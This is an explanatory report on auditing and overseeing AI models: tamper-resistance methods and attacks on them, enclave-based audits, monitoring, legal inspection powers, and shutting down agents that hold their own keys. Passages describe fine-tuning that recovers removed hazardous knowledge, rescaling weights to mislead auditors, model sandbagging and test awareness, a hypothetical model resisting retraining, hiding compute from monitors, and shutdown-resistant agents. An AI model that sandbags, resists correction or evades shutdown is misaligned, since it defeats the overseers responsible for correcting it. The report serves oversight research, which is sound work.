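In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model became as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only lowered performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

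Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training documents and also added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that increased the model's errors on medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

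An attacker who has the data left out of a model's training can generally restore the missing knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained without viral proteins. Fine-tuning them on those proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more computing power.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raised a more fundamental doubt when they retested O'Brien's models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A language model calculates how much attention to give each earlier word by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights that produce the queries by 8 and dividing those that produce the keys by 8 leaves the product, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But fine-tuning then changes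 the two sets of weights at different rates, which can make the model much faster or slower to retrain.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP's biology section for 293 steps, with and without this rescaling:

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on new questions |
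|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 (unchanged) | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the original unfiltered model, and the rescaled unfiltered model learned them more slowly than both. Rosati and colleagues suggest that, after accounting for this effect, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. That claim is stronger than the results support, because the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points lower on new questions, and each figure comes from only three runs of an attack much shorter than O'Brien's. The results do show that slow recovery is poor evidence of how much a developer removed.

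### Fine-tuning as an audit method

Auditors usually test a model for dangerous abilities by prompting it. They cannot try every possible prompt, so the worst behaviour they find may not be the worst the model can produce. Che and colleagues borrowed a rule from safety engineering that a system should be tested under more stress than anyone expects in use. An auditor who applies this rule by changing the weights may find an ability before anyone thinks of the prompt that reveals it.

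To test this, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods, including TAR, to try to remove a Llama 3 model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each method and added the published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering disturbed the model's internal activity, one deleted some of its weights, and three were short rounds of fine-tuning, one of them on harmless text.

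These are the results for the original model and the best version from three of the methods:

| Model | WMDP biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed the knowledge. Tampering recovered nearly all of it.

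The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, whose details it kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could draw out, which makes it useful even for closed models, whose users can only send prompts. The estimate is not guaranteed, however, and every model in the unlearning experiments came from the same Llama model.

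Developers have been slow to adopt the method. Che and colleagues noted that Meta's published accounts of its safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### When the safeguard works against the auditor

A safeguard in the weights resists fine-tuning by an auditor as much as by a thief, because both fine-tune the model in the same way. If TAR worked perfectly, an auditor who fine-tuned the model to recover a hidden ability would also fail.

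The TAR model in the table shows how hard such a failure is to interpret. Its low score after tampering could mean that the knowledge was gone, that the safeguard was still suppressing it, or that the model was too damaged to answer. The conversation score suggests that damage explains at least part of it. But other attacks have extracted knowledge from models with this kind of safeguard without any fine-tuning. An auditor who relied on fine-tuning alone could therefore seriously underestimate what the model knows.

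The simplest remedy is for the developer to give the auditor the version from before it added the safeguard. TAR starts from such a version, so the developer only has to keep it. *Frontier AI Auditing* already recommends giving auditors access to training processes as well as to a model's internals. But outside researchers who download an open-weight model would get only the protected version. Open-weight models are normally the easiest to study because nobody has to ask permission, and effective tamper resistance would remove part of that advantage.

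A dishonest developer could also use Rosati's rescaling to mislead an auditor. It could claim to have filtered its data, rescale an unfiltered model so that it recovers slowly, and offer the slow recovery as proof. The auditor could not detect this from the model's outputs, because rescaling leaves them unchanged. Unlike an obfuscated model, a rescaled one takes little effort to deal with. The auditor can try several rescalings, each of which takes one pass over the relevant weights, and judge the model by its fastest recovery.

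### Does filtering hide anything?

Supporters of filtering can reply that when auditors find no dangerous knowledge in a filtered model, they aren't being misled, because the model never acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues add that an ability's failure to return under many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that the model lacks it. Their results support this argument for factual knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't display the possible answers, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back.

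The argument is weaker when the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when shown the abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. A filtered model may therefore be much more capable with a search tool than without one, so an auditor should test it with the tools its users will have. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for such material don't need the model to find it. Those people may still need the model's help to understand the material.

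Filtering training data also appears to limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, so removing documents does not reliably prevent either. The insurance model's rejection of claims from one town is more like a tendency, so its developer would still have to let an auditor look for it, even after filtering the data carefully.

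A model that lacks an ability may still learn it quickly. Rosati and colleagues give the example of a tiny model that multiplies its input by a number *a* and should return the input unchanged. When *a* is 0, the model always outputs 0 and contains no information about the task. A single step of fine-tuning can change *a* to 1, which makes every answer correct. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that an auditor who correctly finds an ability absent may still need to report how quickly the model can acquire it.

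### Repairing a protected model

The developer might want to correct the bias against the town by fine-tuning the model on fairly decided claims. TAR should not directly prevent this, since it only trains the model to resist relearning the guarded subject. Problems are more likely with related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppressing knowledge of medicine also made the models worse at biology, though to a lesser extent. An insurer that covers hospitals or laboratories might need knowledge close to what the developer suppressed.

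Correcting a model can also break its safeguards. In O'Brien's experiments, fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. A developer that relies on circuit breaking would therefore have to retest its safeguards after every correction, including any that a regulator ordered.

Filtering training data seems to interfere less with repair. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, despite the worry that a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. A developer that has removed too much can train the model on the missing documents if it kept them. The developer can also supply documents while the model is in use, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest doing only for trusted customers.

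### A model that opposes being changed

TAR, unlearning and filtering are protections that a developer installs. The developer decides what they guard, can keep an unprotected version, and can leave them out of the next model. A model that itself opposed being changed would differ from these, even if it looked equally robust in a test. It might behave well during retraining and return to its old behaviour afterwards, or conceal an ability from an auditor. Nobody would have chosen what it protected, so it would defend its faults along with everything else. It would also mostly resist the people responsible for correcting it, because they normally do the retraining, and they would have no key to bypass its resistance. For a model with good values to resist only thieves, it would have to recognise them reliably, and a thief can pose as the developer. If it mistook the developer for a thief,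 the developer might be unable to correct even that mistake. Such resistance is therefore a failure of correction, and a developer should not count it as a security feature. Testing the version from before the safeguard was added can help an auditor distinguish this resistance from an installed protection. If that version also resists retraining, the safeguard is not the cause.

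## Inspecting a model without taking it out

Auditors can examine a closed model in detail if the developer gives them its weights, which developers rarely do, or if they can run their tests where the weights already are. Since 2024, several groups have tried the second approach by putting the auditor's test and the developer's model in the same enclave.

### What each kind of access reveals

Outside evaluators usually get only black-box access, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). They send prompts through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and read the answers. In the insurance example, an auditor could submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's town. The results would show that the town matters and how much, but not why. The auditor would also miss any bias they hadn't thought to look for.

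The model may also underperform on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites this warning as a reason for regulators to demand more than API access. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

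A developer can improve black-box testing without revealing the model's weights. It can switch off the filters around the model, let the auditor read the raw reasoning, or report the exact probability of each possible answer. With probabilities, the auditor can see how close even an approved claim came to rejection, and so needs fewer claims to detect a small bias.

An auditor with white-box access can study the model's internal calculations. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect whether the model's internal activity represents something in particular, such as the claimant's town. Another is the gradient, which measures how strongly each part of a claim affects the decision. The auditor can also steer the model by changing some of its internal numbers while it runs. If weakening the model's representation of the town stops the rejections, that is good evidence that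 the town was causing them.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors need this kind of access to find hidden risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* gives three examples of what black-box tests cannot reliably detect: suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove properly. Auditors with white-box access may miss them too, since a dishonest developer may be able to hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights.

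Steering can also help when a model realises it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need white-box access because models do not always mention this realisation in their written reasoning, and cited tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used steering. Apollo would itself benefit from wider access, but an auditor who can only read a model's text cannot see what the model leaves out.

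An auditor can learn things from documents and interviews that no test of the model can reveal. The developer's records might show which old claims the model was trained on, when each version went into service, and whether an employee had already noticed the pattern. But the auditor is relying on what people wrote down and are willing to say, and needs tests to check it.

### Why each side keeps its secrets

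Developers fear that an auditor with a copy of the weights might leak them or let them be stolen. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unencrypted weights of a leading closed model so that the evaluator could keep its test questions secret. Even the size of the weights file or of the code that runs the model can be a trade secret, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

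Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test is much less useful once its questions are in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's API gives the developer those questions. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) maintain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that these measures have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. All three work at Google, and an evaluator cannot independently check such a promise.

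*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes external evaluation as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Having auditors work in a guarded room, an option Apollo Research mentions in its summary of an earlier paper, keeps the developer's weights in the building but still sends the auditors' questions to the developer's computers, so it protects only the developer's privacy.

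### Bringing the test to the model

Trask and colleagues explain the enclave solution with a well-known puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that compares two numbers, announces the result and deletes everything. Both check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then send in their balances.

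An audit is more complicated because the programs may be secret too. The developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and the auditor may not want to show how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out of the enclave.

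This protects the auditor's questions from theft, but it does not guarantee a reliable test. Hidden code that does only harmless arithmetic could still recognise test claims and treat them more leniently, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. To rule this out, the auditor would have to read the code or confirm that the same code handles real customers' claims.

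The full procedure, which uses OpenMined's free software PySyft, goes roughly like this:

1. The developer or the auditor rents an enclave and starts it. Whoever does so can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that works with it.
4. Each uploads its real model or test, along with its code.
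5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that an enclave's starting program is not confidential. Secret code must therefore be sent encrypted, and no earlier than step 4.

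### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind at the University of Cambridge and measured its cost. They used AWS's Nitro Enclaves to test a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The enclave ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. It then produced an attestation, intended for a public log, that tied the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

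Their enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on ordinary processor cores, and they had to compress it to fit:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

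Based on the figures in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger rented machine for the same number of cores.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than money. At these rates, a million-token audit would cost only $58 but take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, and the overhead was much lower than that in the later experiments, which did use GPUs.

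Compression means that the audited model is not quite the one customers use. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the two versions. The statement proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way, and the compressed model's lower score suggests that it sometimes behaves differently.

### A secret model and a secret test

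OpenMined, a nonprofit, first tried its method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, neither side risked exposing anything confidential. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were public.

The second attempt, announced in August 2026, involved real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller closed models, which ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in a Google Cloud enclave. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested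 the model with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not the model. Its main result is that a large developer's lawyers and security staff agreed to it. Negotiating the legal agreements and reviewing the code took more effort than dealing with the computing overhead, and this will matter to any auditor who needs more than one round of tests.

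The paper acknowledges three compromises. Google could not replace all the proprietary parts of the code that runs the model, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from source and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The last of these is the most serious. Trask and colleagues base the enclave's protection on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not work together against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer of the model under test, so it had a possible motive to do so. AVERI was still better off than with a promise alone, because Google would have had to deliberately subvert its own system to read the prompts. But a sceptical regulator would want the enclave in another company's data centre, as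 in the insurance example.

The pilot also gave the evaluators no view of the model's internals. They sent prompts and read answers, as they could have done through an API. The pilot showed how to keep the evaluators' questions secret, but not how to find out why a model behaves as it does.

### Reading a large model's internal activity

In 2026, Alejandro Tlaie of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested the missing part. He ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The model has about 744 billion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as Schnabl's. He copied out its internal activity with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that is essentially the recording tool the insurance auditor wanted to add.

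McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the enclaves, report in their post that with the tool running, the enclave added 33% to the running time for GLM-5.1 and 38% for a second model. Without the tool, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by only 6.7%, in line with the 5 to 7% that OpenMined quotes for a model of this size.

The difference comes from how a GPU receives its instructions. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token, and the GPU replays them all on a single command. The tool cannot copy anything out during a replay, so it makes the main processor send the instructions one at a time. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which slows each of these exchanges.

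These percentages compare the tool inside an enclave with the same tool outside one, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool itself, which is larger. For the second model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. A white-box audit would have taken nearly five times as long as ordinary use, mostly because of the tool. That is tolerable for an audit of a few thousand claims, but not for every claim the insurer receives. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could slow down only the parts of the model it was recording.

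The tool's recordings can reveal parts of the model, so somebody has to decide which of them may leave the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would return the findings of an analysis without revealing the weights, and controls on how much could leave. It describes the enclaves as ready for use, but the interface as a design that still needs to be built and tested.

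Neither experiment tested a white-box audit on a secret model, because Google's pilot did not include a white-box audit and the model Pour Demain inspected was not secret.

### Monitoring a model in use

An audit examines one version of a model at one time. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how software in an enclave could also check a model continuously, without letting the checkers read users' private data. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship with the technical governance team of MIRI, a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty to restrict advanced AI. The post does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

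In this design, the enclave runs the model only as part of an approved program. The program passes every request through safety filters and regularly adds a summary of its work to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A second sealed system determines how to handle the requests that the filters flag. In the insurance example, the program could count rejections by town and publish monthly totals, so the regulator would see the pattern without reading any claims.

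Gloria Z is hopeful partly because companies such as Apple and WhatsApp already build much of this machinery to protect their users' privacy. Regulators could add their own requirements to existing products without having to persuade companies to build something unprofitable.

*Auditor in a box* proposes something similar for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the developer promises to store nothing. A looser version would let the developer monitor for safety, but only within limits others can verify. The post distinguishes securing the box from agreeing on what it should do and what happens when it makes a mistake. The second problem remains even when the two sides trust each other.

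Gloria Z raises several doubts about relying on enclaves for this, the first being that an attestation may omit something important. A program's behaviour can depend on settings the measurement leaves out, a weakness Trail of Bits emphasised in an audit of WhatsApp's system. The measurement also describes the software as it started, and an attacker may change the software later. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own sandbox, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the system would halt. That would happen only if something kept measuring the software while it ran.

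A more basic gap is that an attestation covers only one enclave on a machine. The operator could start a second enclave beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, an operator who hid 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs could reach the treaty's strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days.

To look for hidden work, inspectors could measure the data centre's power use and network traffic and compare them with what the operator has declared. They could rerun a random sample of the declared work in their own enclave. They could also demand a quick calculation that uses the declared weights, since a GPU without those weights in its memory could not answer in time.

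Gloria Z is most concerned that outsiders cannot inspect the chips and have to trust the manufacturer's keys. A few projects publish open designs for security chips, and some commercial products use these designs, but factories and supply chains remain largely closed to inspection.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and reaches a similar conclusion. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and is determined to cheat. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and mostly agreed.

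These doubts are much more serious for a treaty than for an insurance regulator. A government could pressure a chip maker or hide a building full of GPUs. An insurer that wants to reject a few more claims probably won't try to forge attestation keys, and has easier ways to cheat.

### What enclave audits still cannot do

An auditor investigating the rejected claims would not know at the start which tests to run. A probe might show that the model represents the town strongly in one layer. The auditor might then steer that layer, and the result would suggest another test. Under Trask's procedure, both sides have to approve every new program. A 20-step investigation would need 20 approvals, and people were already the slowest part of the pilot.

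A set of operations approved in advance would let the auditor choose where to place a probe or what to steer without asking each time. But the auditor would be limited to methods the designers had thought of, and a more permissive set would also let an intruder do more.

A developer that has to approve the test code can also block the test. If it expected an embarrassing result, it could reject the code, keep asking for changes or, if it had started the enclave, switch the enclave off. Even a cooperative developer could learn from the code what the auditor is looking for, such as an interest in towns. Blacking out the code hides this, but gives the developer a plausible reason to refuse. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting an independent reviewer approve tests, and by limiting the review to whether the code could leak the weights.

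It is also hard to prove that the audited model is the one making the decisions. Schnabl and colleagues offer the most complete solution. After the audit, the model runs for customers in another enclave, which loads only weights whose hash matches the audited version. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the model's audit result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show that the model driving the car had passed its audit. A claimant could also use one to check which model had rejected their claim.

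The signed statement covers only claims that reach the enclave. An insurer could send other claims to a different model and attach no statement. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a statement with every decision, so that any decision without one would stand out.

That would still leave everything around the model unchecked. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system, which adds data, filters and a user interface. The same model can be part of many systems with different risks. If the insurer added a rule that rejected claims from the town after the model had approved them, every attestation would still be valid. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the model's signed answers with the letters claimants received.

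### Legal rights to inspect

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Refusing access to a model is one ground for a fine. The regulation specifying what access can involve, which can include access to the model's weights, took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

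The Commission's AI Office began by sending developers formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes these requests as less simple than their title suggested. Staffing may limit how many models the Commission can examine in depth, although it can also appoint outside experts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

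According to Uuk's comments on the March 2026 draft of the regulation, the draft covered every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. It also allowed the Commission to make a developer switch off any logging that could track the evaluators. Switching off the logging would protect the evaluators' questions without an enclave, but the evaluators would have to trust that it was off.

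Uuk asked for access to versions of the model from before the developer added its safeguards, which would help auditors with models built to resist modification. Uuk also proposed that the Commission protect companies that complain by keeping their identities confidential. An insurer that had built its claims system on the developer's model, for example, might fear losing access to the model if it reported the developer to the Commission.

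An enclave audit in which the developer approves every test could conflict with the EU rules, which forbid constraints that seriously impede an evaluation. The Commission could use the same hardware but would need to keep the final say over which tests to run. OpenMined and Pour Demain put a proposal for a European pilot on the programme of a Brussels event in November 2026, with two AI Office specialists on the panel.

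Developers who sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice promise to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Independent evaluators work by agreement with the developer and have none of the Commission's powers.

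In September 2026 California's governor signed a law under which the state will certify independent verification organisations, bodies with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies. *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on 18 September, sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the certification criteria. Certification shows that an auditor is competent and independent, but does not oblige a developer to let the auditor in. The order also directs officials to study by mid-November whether the state could require large developers to host such organisations on their premises for regular audits.

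An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their value will depend on what the auditors can see. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures can do much of the work with documents and interviews, and may never examine the model's internal activity.

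None of these rules sets a technical standard for building models that outsiders can inspect. The EU comes closest, because a developer that has to provide access on request has a strong reason to prepare for it. But the duty applies only once the Commission asks, which may be years after the developer chose its hardware. If the developer had put the insurer's model in a secure weight module with no function for reading internal activity, the Commission could fine the developer but still couldn't read the activity inside the module. It would need another copy of the weights, and would have to establish that the copy matched the one in the module.

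## Stopping a protected system

The protections that keep an auditor out of an enclave guard the confidentiality and integrity of the model inside, but not its availability. NVIDIA acknowledges in the threat model for its protected GPUs that whoever operates the machine can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to start the enclave. An overseer who only wants to halt a model may therefore not need a key. This is the most serious problem with the argument that protection weakens oversight.

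### What the host can still do

Other chip makers take the same position. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compared enclave technologies from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM. None of the four is designed to protect a program against a host that tries to stop it from running. The Linux kernel documentation likewise describes the aims of such technologies as confidentiality and integrity.

Cloud companies want the host to be able to stop a protected system, because they need to take machines back from customers who stop paying. In a discussion among Linux developers, one engineer described the host's power to deny service as something that "everyone just agrees on". Carlos Bilbao, writing from an AMD address, replied that chips might one day guarantee availability, since customers would like it. Overseers should watch for such a feature, because it would prevent the host from shutting the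 system down.

In the insurance example, the host can end the enclave in seconds, which removes the decrypted weights from memory and leaves only the encrypted file on disk. The developer can then keep the model off by refusing to release the key to a new enclave. Most simply, the insurer can stop sending claims to the model and give them to its staff.

Switching off an enclave also destroys the evidence in its sealed memory. An overseer who wants to know what the model was doing has to arrange for a recording before anyone cuts the power.

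### When the host's switch does not help

An insurance regulator may have no authority over the company that hosts an insurer's model, particularly if the data centre is in another country. The regulator can order the insurer to stop using the model, which is enough if the insurer obeys. If the insurer doesn't, the regulator may need a court order against the hosting company, which has done nothing wrong and cannot see what its machines are doing.

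The regulator may also want to stop only one use of the model, such as its decisions on claims from the affected town. The host sees only encrypted traffic, so it cannot pick out those claims. It can shut down the enclave that runs the model, but any other customers who share that enclave would lose the model too. Apple's service for iPhone users would be even harder to stop selectively, because Apple cannot read a request or easily trace it to a person. The less an operator can see, the more of the service it has to shut down to stop one use, unless the approved software can reject particular requests itself.

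A host can switch off only its own machines. Large AI services run on many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) observes that "there's no single plug to pull". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could train it.

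In all these cases, somebody still holds the keys and could refuse to restart the model. A few developers have deliberately built systems in which nobody holds the keys.

### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it do things such as send messages or make payments. Normally the person who runs an agent also holds its passwords. Since 2024, some developers have sealed an agent's passwords and cryptographic keys inside an enclave that never releases them. An attestation then shows outsiders that nobody else can act in the agent's name.

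Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent that had sole control of an account on the social network X and could send and receive a cryptocurrency. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), even the person who launches such an agent cannot extract its keys, inspect its state or sign in its place. People launch these agents mainly to make money. Some would also rather have a machine manage a shared fund than a person who might steal it.

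Many of these agents use blockchains, networks in which thousands of independent computers keep the same records and run the same programs. No one can single-handedly change or stop a program on a blockchain unless its author built in a way to do so. In 2016, stopping a rogue program called The DAO required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network. Agents on the Spore.fun platform keep their keys in enclaves on a network of independently run machines. They raise money by issuing their own tokens and can create more agents.

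Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can decisively intervene when such a system has to stop. They use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the underlying technology resists being stopped by any one party. An ordinary cloud service has low hardness because a regulator can compel its operator to shut it down. Hardness is high for an agent that has its keys in an enclave, its own money and many possible hosts, because there may be nobody able to carry out a court's order to stop it.

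Responsibility is also hard to assign. Hu and Rong examine six layers of technology, from undersea cables up to the agent itself, and find that the people in charge of each layer have a plausible reason not to take responsibility for what happens above it. The owner of a machine that hosts an enclave, for example, cannot know what the enclave is doing.

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed developers, founders and experts who work on these agents. They describe the central problem as an unreliable language model running inside an enclave that prevents people from interfering with the agent. In one incident on Spore.fun, adversaries flooded an agent's social media feed with messages about another agent's token until the agent believed it owned that token. The operator of an ordinary agent could step in at that point, but Hu and colleagues list these agents as having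 no kill switch by default. Adding one would let somebody step in, but it would also restore the human control that the design was meant to remove.

The sample was small, and the researchers found most participants through personal contacts. Still, the interviews suggest that today's agents are easier to stop than their promoters claim. Hu and Rong write that even Spore.fun's developers cannot terminate an agent after launch. But one interviewee reported adding a kill switch there that makes the server stop running any agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. Both accounts could be true if nobody can trigger the switch by hand. Another interviewee thought that most agents would stop working if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside services. Truth Terminal, the best-known early agent, depended on a social media account that the platform could have suspended.

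These agents are hard to stop because they have many hosts. The enclave does not prevent a host from switching off its own machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that disrupting a highly decentralised system usually means compromising many separate parties, and that enclaves work equally well in centralised systems. To survive a shutdown, an agent also needs money to pay another host and a backup of its keys that a new enclave can open. An overseer could therefore target the services an agent depends on. This will become less effective as agents start running open-weight models inside the enclave, because no model provider can then close their accounts.

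An overseer who stops such an agent may struggle to confirm that it has stopped. One interviewee said it was "technically very difficult" to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not start up again elsewhere.

### Key leases

A key lease lets a developer stop a model on a machine the developer does not control. The enclave receives permission to run the model for a limited time or number of requests. It must then get new permission from a licence server, and it stops running the model if none arrives.

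The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents an early prototype, which the institute built with the startup Mithril Security. A "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on its own machines but whom the custodian does not trust with the weights. The custodian wants to keep the weights hidden, get a reliable count of how much the borrower uses the model, and have an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how it works:

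1. The custodian supplies the enclave software, starts a server of its own and sets how many requests the borrower's users may make.
2. The enclave starts up without a model, and the custodian's server sends it one after checking its attestation.
3. Before running each request, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some of the allowance left.
4. When the allowance runs out, the enclave asks for more, and the custodian approves or refuses.
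5. If the custodian turns its server off, the enclave refuses every further request.

The borrower cannot just delete the check in step 3, because the custodian's server would not send the model to an altered program. The borrower could block the connection to the custodian, but then the model would stop.

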